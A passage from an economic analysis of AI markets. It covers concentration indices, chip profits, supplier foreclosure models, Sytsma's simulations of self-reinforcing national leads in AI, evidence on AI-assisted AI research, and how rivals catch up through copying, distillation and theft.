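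| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,400 | 1.4 or fewer |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

(Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips. An 86 percent share alone contributes about 7,400.)

On these figures, models are the least concentrated layer. But the data on models come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models. Its customers can switch between models easily, and its figures leave out most chatbot subscribers and most companies that contract with a single lab.

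Other measures show more concentration. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the index for models at 4,558 in early 2023, falling 54 percent in three years to about 2,090. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent in 18 months. The paper calls the market "moderately concentrated", which was correct when the threshold for high concentration was 2,500. The authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so the market still counts as highly concentrated.

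Companies that build AI into their own software usually reach a model through an *API*, a connection that lets one program use another. Anthropic had 32 percent of use in this market, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026). Those three shares alone give a concentration index of 2,049. The market for models has become much less concentrated since 2023, but outside OpenRouter it looks more like a market of five equal firms than one of nine.

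Measured concentration also depends on whether the unit is the company or the country. Akimitsu reports a concentration index of only about 490 for the organizations that produced frontier models in 2025, but 5,539 for producers' home countries in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on just 23 models released by July. The larger 2025 sample gives a country index of about 4,000, with 79 of the 164 models coming from China and 68 from the United States. Even in that sample, the two countries produced nearly all of the frontier models, though neither dominated the other.

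Chinese firms have gained the most among buyers who can switch easily. Their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33 percent for American models. But if Chinese firms charged a tenth as much as American firms for the same amount of use, they would earn only about 17 percent of the revenue.

Different firms lead in different AI applications, which Akimitsu doesn't measure. Besanson reports 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT in February 2026, and 750 million monthly users for Google's Gemini app at the end of 2025. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, had 54 percent of its segment. Owning software that people already use is clearly an advantage, but it hasn't been enough for Microsoft's Copilot to keep its share of paying AI users. That share fell from 18.8 to 11.5 percent in six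 months, even though Copilot is part of the most widely used office software.

### Profits in chips

The largest profits are in chips. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, the chip designer NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, with $107.6 billion of it from data centers. Its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is well above the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are less than $40 billion a quarter at their latest run rates.

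NVIDIA's gross margin was 74.8 percent, meaning that it spent about $25 on making its products for every $100 customers paid. Some of this profit reflects a shortage of chips and may shrink as supply grows. NVIDIA forecasts a margin of 71 to 72 percent for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That forecast assumes no sales of computing products to data centers in China, so NVIDIA already lacks access to part of the world market.

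A dominant position doesn't guarantee this kind of income. TSMC and ASML are at least as dominant in their parts of the chip supply chain as NVIDIA is in its own, and NVIDIA depends on both, yet NVIDIA keeps most of what its customers pay.

NVIDIA's high margin on chips gives large AI companies a reason to make their own. Google trains its models on chips it designed, and Amazon and Microsoft have also developed chips. These companies still pay for design and manufacturing, but they avoid much of NVIDIA's markup. Economists call this *vertical integration*, the combination of successive stages of production in one company. Korinek and Vipra point out that it can lower prices for customers, because only one company adds a markup instead of two.

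Integration can also give a firm control over something its competitors need. NVIDIA offers its own AI models, and secwatch.observer reports that the company has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. The big cloud companies own stakes in AI labs. For example, Amazon and Google's parent company have both invested in Anthropic. The separate indices for cloud computing and models don't capture these ties.

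### Selling a strong model or keeping it

A developer with the best model can sell access to everyone or keep the model and use it to compete in other industries. Selling usually pays better when the lead is moderate.

Suppose a new model saves law firms $50 more per case than the next best one, and there are a million cases a year. If the developer sells access, it can charge up to $50 more per case than its rival, or an extra $50 million a year. If it keeps the model and opens a law firm that can handle 50,000 cases a year, the model's advantage is worth at most $2.5 million, because clients can still go to firms that use the rival model. Even if customers bargained the extra charge down to $15 a case, selling access would bring in an extra $15 million. Keeping the model is more profitable only if the share of the work the developer could do itself is larger than the share of the model's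 added value it could collect in fees.

For a general-purpose model, the same comparison applies in thousands of industries, and no AI company has the staff, licenses and customers to enter more than a few. Selling widely also helps pay for training. Selling access is less attractive if it helps rivals copy the model, or if chips are so scarce that each sale takes computing power from a more valuable use inside the company, such as research on the next model.

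An AI supplier can also benefit from competition among its customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a supplier that sells to two competing firms, much as OpenAI supplies the legal software companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters. Each firm pays to adapt the supplier's AI model with its own data, then pays again whenever its customers use the adapted model. When the two firms compete harder on quality, the supplier's profit rises and theirs falls. Harder competition on price can do the opposite, because firms with thinner margins have less reason to pay for improvements.

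### When a supplier favors its own products

Most developers sell access to their models and also offer their own applications. Anthropic, for example, supplies models to programming tools that compete with its own tool, Claude Code. Such a developer could give rival applications slower service or fewer features. This would be a form of *foreclosure*, the use of control over an input to shut out competitors.

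Suppose the supplier earns $40 from each customer of its own application and $10 in fees from each customer of a rival application that runs on its model. If it slows the rival down and 100 customers leave, it loses $1,000 in fees. It gains $1,200 if 30 of them move to its own application, but only $800 if 20 do. Foreclosure is profitable in this example when more than a quarter of the departing customers switch to the supplier's application. Fewer will switch if there are good applications based on other companies' models.

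Besanson's paper develops a fuller version. One supplier sells access to a number of identical rivals and runs its own application. The quality of each application depends partly on the service that the supplier provides and partly on the developer's own effort. The supplier first sets the access fee and the quality of service for itself and its rivals. Rivals then decide whether to enter, and consumers choose an application. The supplier gives its rivals worse service than it gives itself if:

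a × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × r × e ÷ q

The left side measures what the supplier gains by making its own application relatively better. Here *a* is the share of an application's quality that comes from the supplier's service, *m* is the supplier's profit per customer of its own application, *S* is that application's market share and *s* is each rival's share. The right side measures the fees lost when rivals leave. Here *p* is the access fee, *r* is the chance that a rival enters, *e* is the percentage by which that chance falls when service gets 1 percent worse, and *q* is the quality of service that rivals receive. Discrimination is more attractive when the supplier's own application earns higher profits, and less attractive when fees are higher or rivals leave easily.

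Two of the assumptions exaggerate the danger. The model accounts for competing suppliers only to the extent that *e* includes rivals who take their business elsewhere. It also assumes that each rival pays a flat fee, so the supplier loses no fees when it takes customers from a rival that stays. Real suppliers mostly charge by use, so they lose fees when their rivals lose customers.

Besanson also estimates how much each large company would discriminate against rivals, but his numbers don't follow from his formula. He gives Google a gap of 0.27 between its own service and its rivals', on a scale from 0 to 1. With his inputs for Google, the left side of the condition can't exceed 0.084, and the gap must be smaller than that. The model is useful for showing which circumstances encourage foreclosure, but not for ranking companies.

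In an extension of the model, a supplier treats its rivals well until they depend on it. Once they have built their products around its AI model and switching would be expensive, it can worsen their service until they are only just willing to stay. Korinek and Vipra raise a similar concern about OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft for cloud computing while Microsoft was developing competing models.

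Competition has restrained some of this so far. In 2026, Microsoft let users of its office software choose Anthropic's Claude for several functions instead of keeping the software tied to OpenAI's models. Besanson found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic favored Claude Code over other programming tools. Anthropic earned about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses and API customers, so it had a lot to lose by driving them away.

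### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A supplier can also withhold its best model from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale and gave about a dozen partners access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said it restricted access to the stronger model because of a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, selected organizations could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

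Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. This lead was moderate, but in cybersecurity a slightly better model can succeed at an attack that others can't.

Besanson treats the restricted release of Mythos as a possible case of foreclosure. He puts the gap between Mythos and Opus in cybersecurity at 25 to 40 percent, and estimates that about 95 percent of paying customers had no access to Mythos. In his model, the supplier gains more from withholding as the gap or the share of excluded customers grows. But he notes that a restricted release can benefit society if the model is dangerous. OpenAI had previously given Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put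 them ahead of their competitors even though no comparable danger justified restricting the model.

His model implies that the advantage lasts as long as the supplier chooses to withhold the AI model. That holds only if nobody else can build an equal one, and rivals who are seven months behind have a good chance of building one. Anthropic itself ended the general exclusion sooner. In June 2026, as announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Restricting certain requests instead of most customers fits the security reason better than an attempt to shut out competitors. The partners still had about two months to secure their software with a model that their own competitors couldn't buy.

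## When a lead grows by feeding on itself

Two months of exclusive access to a better model are worth little if competitors then catch up, but far more if the company can use that time to get further ahead. Better AI may help its developer build the next model, wide use may show the developer what to improve, and higher income may pay for more chips. But rivals shrink the lead by copying, hiring and investing. The third premise, that the lead lasts or grows, depends on whether the leader improves at least as fast as its rivals.

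Sytsma's report on decisive economic advantage, which RAND published in February 2026, models both sides with one set of equations. It compares two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each can be a single country or a group of allies.

### The equations

Each bloc makes a single kind of good with capital, such as buildings and machines, and labor, which can be human or AI. Its *technology* is how much it produces with each unit of labor. Its *deployment* is how much labor it has per person, including the AI it puts to work. If AI does the work of three extra people for every human worker, the bloc has four units of labor per person.

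The model expresses every lead as a log gap, so advantages in different areas add up:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Here 0.3 is roughly capital's share of income in rich countries. When a bloc becomes more productive, investing there earns a higher return, so its capital per person rises. If investment adjusts quickly, the capital gap and the income gap both equal the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. A leader with 10 percent better technology and 10 percent more labor per person then has 21 percent more income per person.

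The model also tracks *hardware*, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that a bloc has for running AI. Three equations describe how the gaps change in a year:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − τ × hardware shortfall

change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The hardware shortfall is the deployment gap minus the hardware gap, or zero if the hardware gap is larger. When there is a shortfall, the hardware gap also replaces the deployment gap in the first equation, because a bloc can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

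| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast a technology gap shrinks (negative) or grows (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
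| τ | How strongly a hardware shortfall holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |

A λ of −0.2 means that catching up removes about a fifth of the gap each year, which alone would halve the gap in three and a half years. Sytsma took the catch-up rates from older technologies. Knowledge from corporate research, for instance, loses about 15 percent of its value a year, and smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption. Measured rates for AI could be quite different.

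The parameter λx combines two opposite effects. Copying shrinks a technology gap, while using better AI for AI research widens it. If the research effect is stronger, λx is positive and the gap feeds on itself, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. If copying is stronger, λx is negative, but a lead can still grow in two other ways.

### The deployment loop

Economists call improvement that comes from experience *learning by doing*. A developer whose AI handles millions of real tasks can see where it fails and fix the faults. The better AI then attracts more users, whose tasks provide more experience.

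Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, β and ρ are both 0.3, and hardware is plentiful. The leader starts with technology and deployment gaps of 0.10 each. In a year, copying reduces the technology gap by 0.02, while experience from wider deployment adds 0.03. The deployment gap changes by the same amounts. Both gaps therefore grow by 10 percent a year and double about every seven years.

If β and ρ are only 0.1, each gap gains 0.01 and loses 0.02, so the lead halves about every seven years. The lead also shrinks if catch-up is faster. With β and ρ back at 0.3 but both λ at −0.4, each gap gains 0.03 and loses 0.04.

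The general condition follows from the first two equations. The technology gap grows if what it gains from deployment exceeds what it loses to copying:

deployment gap ÷ technology gap > −λx ÷ β

The deployment gap grows if what it gains from better technology exceeds what it loses as the follower catches up:

deployment gap ÷ technology gap < ρ ÷ −λz

Both gaps can grow at once only if the lower limit on this ratio is below the upper one. Multiplying out, the minus signs cancel and the condition becomes:

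βρ > λxλz

In the first example, the lead grows because 0.09 is greater than 0.04. It doesn't grow with weaker learning, where 0.01 is less than 0.04, or with faster catch-up, where 0.09 is less than 0.16. If the condition holds but the lead starts out lopsided, one gap shrinks at first while the other grows, and eventually both grow.

The condition doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so a moderate lead can grow just as a large one can. But growth from a small start can take a long time. Suppose the leader in the first example has 20 percent more income, with the advantage split evenly between technology and deployment. The log income gap doubles about every seven years, and each doubling squares the income ratio, so the leader has 44 percent more income after seven years and about twice the follower's income after 14. After 20 years, it has 3.8 times as much. It would need about 32 years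 to become a hundred times as rich.

### The hardware loop

If the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, hardware determines how much AI it actually uses. With quick investment, the income gap then equals the technology gap plus the hardware gap. Putting that into the third equation gives:

change in hardware gap = μ × technology gap + (λh + μ) × hardware gap

This has the same form as the deployment equation did, with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz. The condition for growth therefore becomes:

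βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use of AI. Experience from that use improves the technology and raises income further. In this loop, a chip shortage protects the leader, because the richer bloc can afford to relieve its own shortage first.

Suppose λx and λh are both −0.2 and β is 0.6. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.02, and the lead doubles about every seven years. If μ is 0.02, the left side is 0.012 and the right side is 0.036, so the lead halves about every nine years.

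Sytsma chose the range for μ to represent extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of national income a year. The low end is close to the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, which was running at about $410 billion a year. The high end would be comparable to a wartime mobilization. With both λ values at −0.2, the loop can't sustain itself unless μ is above 0.033, even if β has its highest value of 1. On Sytsma's scale, that means extra spending of more than 3 percent of national income a year. The scale is approximate because μ multiplies a log gap in income and isn't itself a share of income.

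The hardware loop can continue even when the follower's models are nearly as good as the leader's. In a shorter essay, Sytsma points out that the efficiency gains behind DeepSeek's success did not narrow the infrastructure gap. A country may build an excellent model and still lack the data centers to use it across its economy.

Slow investment in ordinary capital, such as factories, delays the growth of the income gap. But it doesn't stop an unstable deployment loop, because the technology and deployment gaps keep widening in the meantime.

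### The simulations

Since nobody knows the true values of these parameters, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. In each run, the leader begins with a temporary head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it pulls ahead of the follower for reasons outside the model. Investment is fast in half the runs and slow in the rest.

He paid special attention to runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year, which means 28 percent a year if the follower grows by 2 percent. At a 100-fold gap, with μ at its highest value, the leader would spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower's whole economy produces in ten.

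The lead eventually disappears in 21 percent of the runs and reaches 100-fold in 51 percent. In the remaining 28 percent, the parameters favor divergence, but the lead doesn't reach 100-fold in time. Lowering the benchmark to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it.

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but barely changes the share of runs that converge. With fast investment, 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start reach 100-fold, compared with 62 percent with a 24-month head start. The shorter head starts fit a moderate lead better because, at the average strength in the simulations, three months make the leader's technology about 13 percent better, while 24 months make it 2.7 times as good.

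Of the 2,024 runs that reach 100-fold, 1,942 include self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). The hardware loop is responsible for 80 of the other 82, and the deployment loop for two. A leader that deploys more and more AI usually runs short of hardware, and then the hardware loop takes over.

Sytsma doesn't report how many of the 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing technology, but simple arithmetic gives an estimate. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and three-eighths of that range is negative. About 1,500 runs should therefore lack self-reinforcement. In the other 2,500, the lead always diverges, because λz is negative throughout and βρ can't be less than a negative number. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

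| | Runs (estimate) | Converge | Diverge but stay below 100-fold (estimate) | Reach 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | 2,500 | 0 | 560 | 1,942 |
| No self-reinforcement | 1,500 | 844 | 570 | 82 |

Only about 5 percent of the runs without self-reinforcement reach a 100-fold gap, compared with 78 percent of those with it. Half of all runs end in extreme dominance largely because five-eighths of the range chosen for λx is positive. Someone who gives self-reinforcement only a 10 percent chance, but accepts everything else in the simulations, should put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent.

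Divergence can also be mild. In the divergent runs that stay below the benchmark, the leader's income after 20 years averages only 1.3 times the follower's. If the two had started equal, the leader would have grown 1.3 percentage points faster each year. Many of the head starts create a larger income gap on their own. With fast investment, six months of average advantages in technology and deployment would give the leader about 1.65 times the follower's income. Sytsma classifies runs by whether their parameters favor divergence, so in some of these "divergent" runs the lead may have shrunk after the head start ended.

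According to Sytsma's essay, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases take about three years.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times its own. Slowing the leader's research and restricting its hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in up to 93 percent of cases when technology was not self-reinforcing, but in at most 12 percent when it was. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented the gap in at most 19 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology and 1 percent with it. Earlier action was more effective. A follower can restrict the leader's hardware only if it or its allies control something the leader needs.

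### How far to trust the numbers

Sytsma acknowledges that the two parameters driving the deployment loop, β and ρ, have no empirical basis, and gives each a range from 0 to 1 to cover everything from no effect to a dominant one. That choice still influences the results. At the midpoint of both ranges, βρ is 0.25, while λxλz is only about 0.03 at the midpoint of the catch-up rates, excluding positive values of λx. A typical draw therefore strongly favors the deployment loop, at least until hardware runs short.

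Small errors in estimating these parameters can change the outcome greatly. In the earlier example, with a 20 percent lead and β and ρ at 0.30, the leader had 3.8 times the follower's income after 20 years. If β and ρ are just over 0.36, the leader has 100 times the follower's income. No existing measurement of learning by doing in AI is precise enough to distinguish between those values. Korinek and Vipra observe that a model's quality doesn't come mainly from user data, which suggests that β may be low.

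The upper limit on λx comes from a chain of assumptions. AI software has been improving at a rate equivalent to a doubling of computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that automating AI research could make this progress three to six times as fast, and Sytsma uses a factor of four. He then assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the economy's technology and that a quarter of it stays out of the follower's reach:

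0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research, but with a moderate lead, the follower would probably do the same a few months later. The result is also an amount by which the gap grows each year, whereas λx is a percentage growth rate, so the two match only if the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For smaller leads, the calculation doesn't really show how large λx could be.

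The model also assumes that AI can replace human labor in every job, which is well beyond the abilities of AI in late 2026. In an appendix, Sytsma considers the case where AI and human labor are imperfect substitutes. The income gap still consists of capital, technology and deployment gaps, but a lead in deployment may be worth more or less than it is under perfect substitution.

Suppose AI provides nine times as much labor as humans. With perfect substitution, 1 percent more AI adds 0.9 percent to total labor. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 between AI and human labor, the same increase adds 0.75 percent. When AI is scarce, an increase in AI can add more under imperfect substitution. If AI provides only a ninth as much labor as humans, 1 percent more AI adds 0.1 percent under perfect substitution and 0.25 percent when the elasticity is 2. Sytsma therefore concludes that imperfect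 substitution changes the speed and strength of divergence but doesn't rule it out.

This is a good reply, but it covers only elasticities above 1. When the elasticity is below 1, human work becomes a bottleneck, because more AI is of little use without more people to work with it. If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI again provides nine times as much labor as humans, 1 percent more AI adds only 0.1 percent to total labor, and each further increase adds less. A large lead in deployment would then add little to income, which would weaken both the deployment and hardware loops. AI that depends on human guidance for much of its work may be closer to this case than to perfect substitution.

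The model's two blocs don't trade goods with each other, so the follower can't benefit by buying the leader's AI services. Each bloc also has competitive markets with no monopoly profits. The model can therefore show one bloc pulling ahead in output, but not whether an AI company would keep the gains.

Finally, the model's parameters stay the same however large the gap becomes, even though a follower that is far behind has more to copy and stronger reasons to try. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up sped up as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

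### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Self-reinforcing technology accounts for nearly all of the 100-fold outcomes, so the most important evidence concerns AI's contribution to AI research. Google DeepMind formally assessed its own research in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026. The report found no significant acceleration of the research process from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

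AI writes more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build its successors, is a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. The AI helps to design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find errors, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that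 AI agents also control part of the computing power that Google uses to develop the next Gemini models.

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because AI can be a major factor in a lab's progress without multiplying its speed. Suppose programming takes up 30 percent of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The total time falls by 27 percent, which is useful but far from an explosion. Even instant programming would save only 30 percent, because training runs, experiments and decisions would take as long as before.

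The October assessment is the better evidence on overall speed because it addressed that question directly. A company might want to reassure the public in a safety report and impress it in an interview, so neither account is fully impartial. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but this isn't strong evidence of acceleration because they were versions of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth. Faisal also reports that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

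Even a large speed-up wouldn't by itself show that λx is positive. If AI doubles the pace of research at every leading lab, a follower that was six months behind stays six months behind, though that lag now represents a larger gap. When software progress is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a six-month lag is a twofold difference, and if the doubling time falls to three months, it becomes fourfold. After this one-time increase, the gap stops growing unless the leader's research continues to speed up more than the follower's.

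A lead in AI could keep growing if the leader kept its best model for its own researchers, or if it had far more computing power for AI agents to use in experiments. There is little sign of this among the top labs so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the same scores in late November 2026, although both companies had been using AI heavily in their own work. This is only weak evidence about the future, because a feedback loop that depends on AI doing research with little human help may not have started yet.

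### Increasing dominance among companies

Sytsma's blocs are entire economies, but economists have long asked similar questions about companies. Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan studied learning by doing in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994). In their model, two firms with slightly different products compete for one buyer after another. Each sale gives the winner experience that lowers its future costs, until it has nothing left to learn.

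Cabral and Riordan call it *increasing dominance* when the leading firm is more likely to win the next sale. In a stronger form, its chance of winning also rises as its lead grows. One reason to expect this is the leader's lower costs. Another is that the leader often has more to lose, since a rival that catches up will force prices down, so it may accept a lower price now to protect its position.

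Dominance doesn't always increase, however. Cabral and Riordan proved that it does if firms care very little about future profits or care about them almost as much as present ones, but they found examples between these extremes where it doesn't. A follower that is one sale away from much lower costs may want that sale more than the leader does. And because learning eventually ends, a follower that keeps winning some customers can catch up in the long run.

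The lagging firm may not survive. When Cabral and Riordan added fixed costs to their model and let firms leave the market, the leader could gain by cutting its price to drive the other firm out.

*Investment and Market Dominance* (2001), by Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler, looks at investment more generally. Its main idea is that improvements are worth more to a firm with more sales. Suppose the leader sells 60 million units a year and its rival sells 40 million. An improvement that saves $1 a unit is worth $60 million a year to the leader and $40 million to the rival. If the improvement costs $50 million a year, only the leader will pay for it. The leader's costs then fall and its sales rise while the rival's sales drop, so the next improvement is worth even more to the leader and even less to the rival.

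Athey and Schmutzler identify two forces that can reverse this. The leader's investment may be less effective, as when the leader has to discover something new while the rival can copy what already exists. In the example, a rival that could make the same improvement for $30 million a year would do so. Also, if firms look far enough ahead, a follower may accept losses now to be in a better position later.

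The share formula and Sytsma's first equation can be combined into a rough condition for AI companies, although neither was designed for this purpose. Suppose a developer learns from its sales, and its lead in quality per dollar is the technology gap. The log gap in sales is then σ − 1 times the technology gap, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. The lead grows if:

β × (σ − 1) > −λx

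When customers switch easily (a high σ), even weak learning (a low β) can sustain a lead, because a small advantage in quality brings many more sales to learn from. With λx at −0.2, β has to exceed 0.067 when σ is 4, but only 0.022 when σ is 10. However, a high σ also means thinner margins, so the leader has less money to reinvest.

The history of the chip industry suggests that learning by doing can be strong without producing a permanent leader. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow examined seven generations of memory chips and found that costs fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. Firms learned three times as much from their own production as from a competitor's, and they learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. In most cases, experience with one generation of chips did little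 to reduce the cost of the next, so a firm's advantage largely expired when a new generation arrived. AI companies may keep more of their advantage, since they can use what they learn from one model's users to train its successor.

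## How quickly rivals catch up

Memory chip makers had to win their lead again with each new generation of chips. AI developers may have to do the same if their know-how soon reaches rival developers or states, a process called *capability diffusion*. For example, DeepSeek shrank OpenAI's lead when it worked out how to build a similar reasoning model. Capability diffusion is different from *adoption*, the spread of AI use among firms, workers and countries. When a hospital starts using ChatGPT, that adoption doesn't change OpenAI's lead over its rivals.

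### Building AI and using it

Slow adoption can give rivals time to catch up, but it can also prolong the leader's advantage. Suppose a company has the only model of its kind for four months. If just 5 percent of potential customers choose a supplier in that time, the other 95 percent will choose after rivals have caught up. Slow adoption helps the leader, however, if firms need years to reorganize their work around a model. Even if firms in a follower country can download an equally good model, firms in the leading country that started earlier will stay more productive long after the technical lead has gone.

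The United States has the best AI models, but people in many other countries use AI more. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), Microsoft estimated that about one in six people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 64 percent of working-age people, and Singapore second, with 61 percent. The United States ranked 24th, with 28 percent. These are rough estimates based on Microsoft's own usage data, and use has probably grown since.

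Firms differ just as much in their use of AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The figure was 55 percent for large firms and 17 percent for small ones, and it ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to 5 percent in Romania. Danish and Romanian firms can buy the same models, so access to the technology can't explain the eightfold difference.

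### The catch-up equation

A follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying is easier from far behind, because there is more to copy. In the simplest model, copying closes a fixed share of the gap each year, written δ (delta):

change in gap = edge − δ × gap

The gap here is a log gap. The edge is how much faster the leader's research moves than the follower's own research, leaving copying aside. When the gap is small, the edge outweighs copying and the gap widens. When it is large, copying outweighs the edge and the gap narrows. It settles where the two are equal:

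settled gap = edge ÷ δ

Suppose the edge is 0.6 a year. If δ is 1.2, the log gap settles at 0.5, which makes the leader 1.65 times as good as the follower. If δ is 0.3, it settles at 2, and the leader is 7.4 times as good. The size of the initial lead doesn't affect where the gap settles, but an initial lead takes longer to wear off when copying is slow. Half of any lead beyond the settled gap disappears in about seven months when δ is 1.2, and in about 28 months when it is 0.3.

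In both cases the follower keeps reaching levels that the leader has already passed, and the leader stays ahead indefinitely. Copying alone can't put a follower in front, because there is nothing left to copy once the two are level. To overtake, a follower must do research faster than the leader, which makes the edge negative.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an equation of this kind to study a possible agreement between two rival powers to pause AI development. In the paper's main scenario, copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, or about 1.3 a year in the units used above. Gan chose this illustrative rate to fit judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower is about six months behind and would take about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely.

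A six-month lag takes 12 months to close because the follower gains less from copying as the gap shrinks. Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead on some scale and gains 10 points a month. The follower also gains 10, 8 from copying and 2 from its own research, so it stays six months behind. If the leader then stops, copying adds only 4 points a month when the gap is down to 30 points, and near the end the follower gains little beyond the 2 points from its own research. It draws level after about a year.

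Sytsma's simulations of diverging economies assume that rivals copy technology much more slowly, closing at most 30 percent of the gap each year. Whole economies change more slowly than AI labs, but if the rate for AI is close to Gan's, fewer of the simulated leads would keep growing.

### How know-how spreads

A rival can learn a lot from a published paper. Even an announcement helps, because knowing that a method works makes it worth trying to reconstruct. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

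People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller developers such as France's Mistral AI, but the richest labs also hire away their rivals' staff. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

An open-weight model gives rivals a finished product to study and adapt, and the developer can't take it back because others already have copies. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

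*Distillation* lets a rival learn from a model whose weights are secret. The rival sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. About 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, according to Epoch AI, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. The rival's model has to be fairly large to benefit fully. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while models distilled from it scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion.

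Rivals can also catch up by stealing. A model's weights are stored as a computer file, so a thief who copied them would immediately have the whole model. Stolen designs and trade secrets are useful too. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China.

A follower can buy some of the leader's advantage. It can buy the same chips or rent them from a cloud company, and either way it benefits from the chip designer's progress.

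Epoch AI points out that all this narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If a published method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a lab with ten times as much computing power still has a tenfold advantage. Big labs also read small labs' papers and study their open models. Distillation is the clearest exception, because the developer of the best model has no better one to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one.

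### What holds followers back

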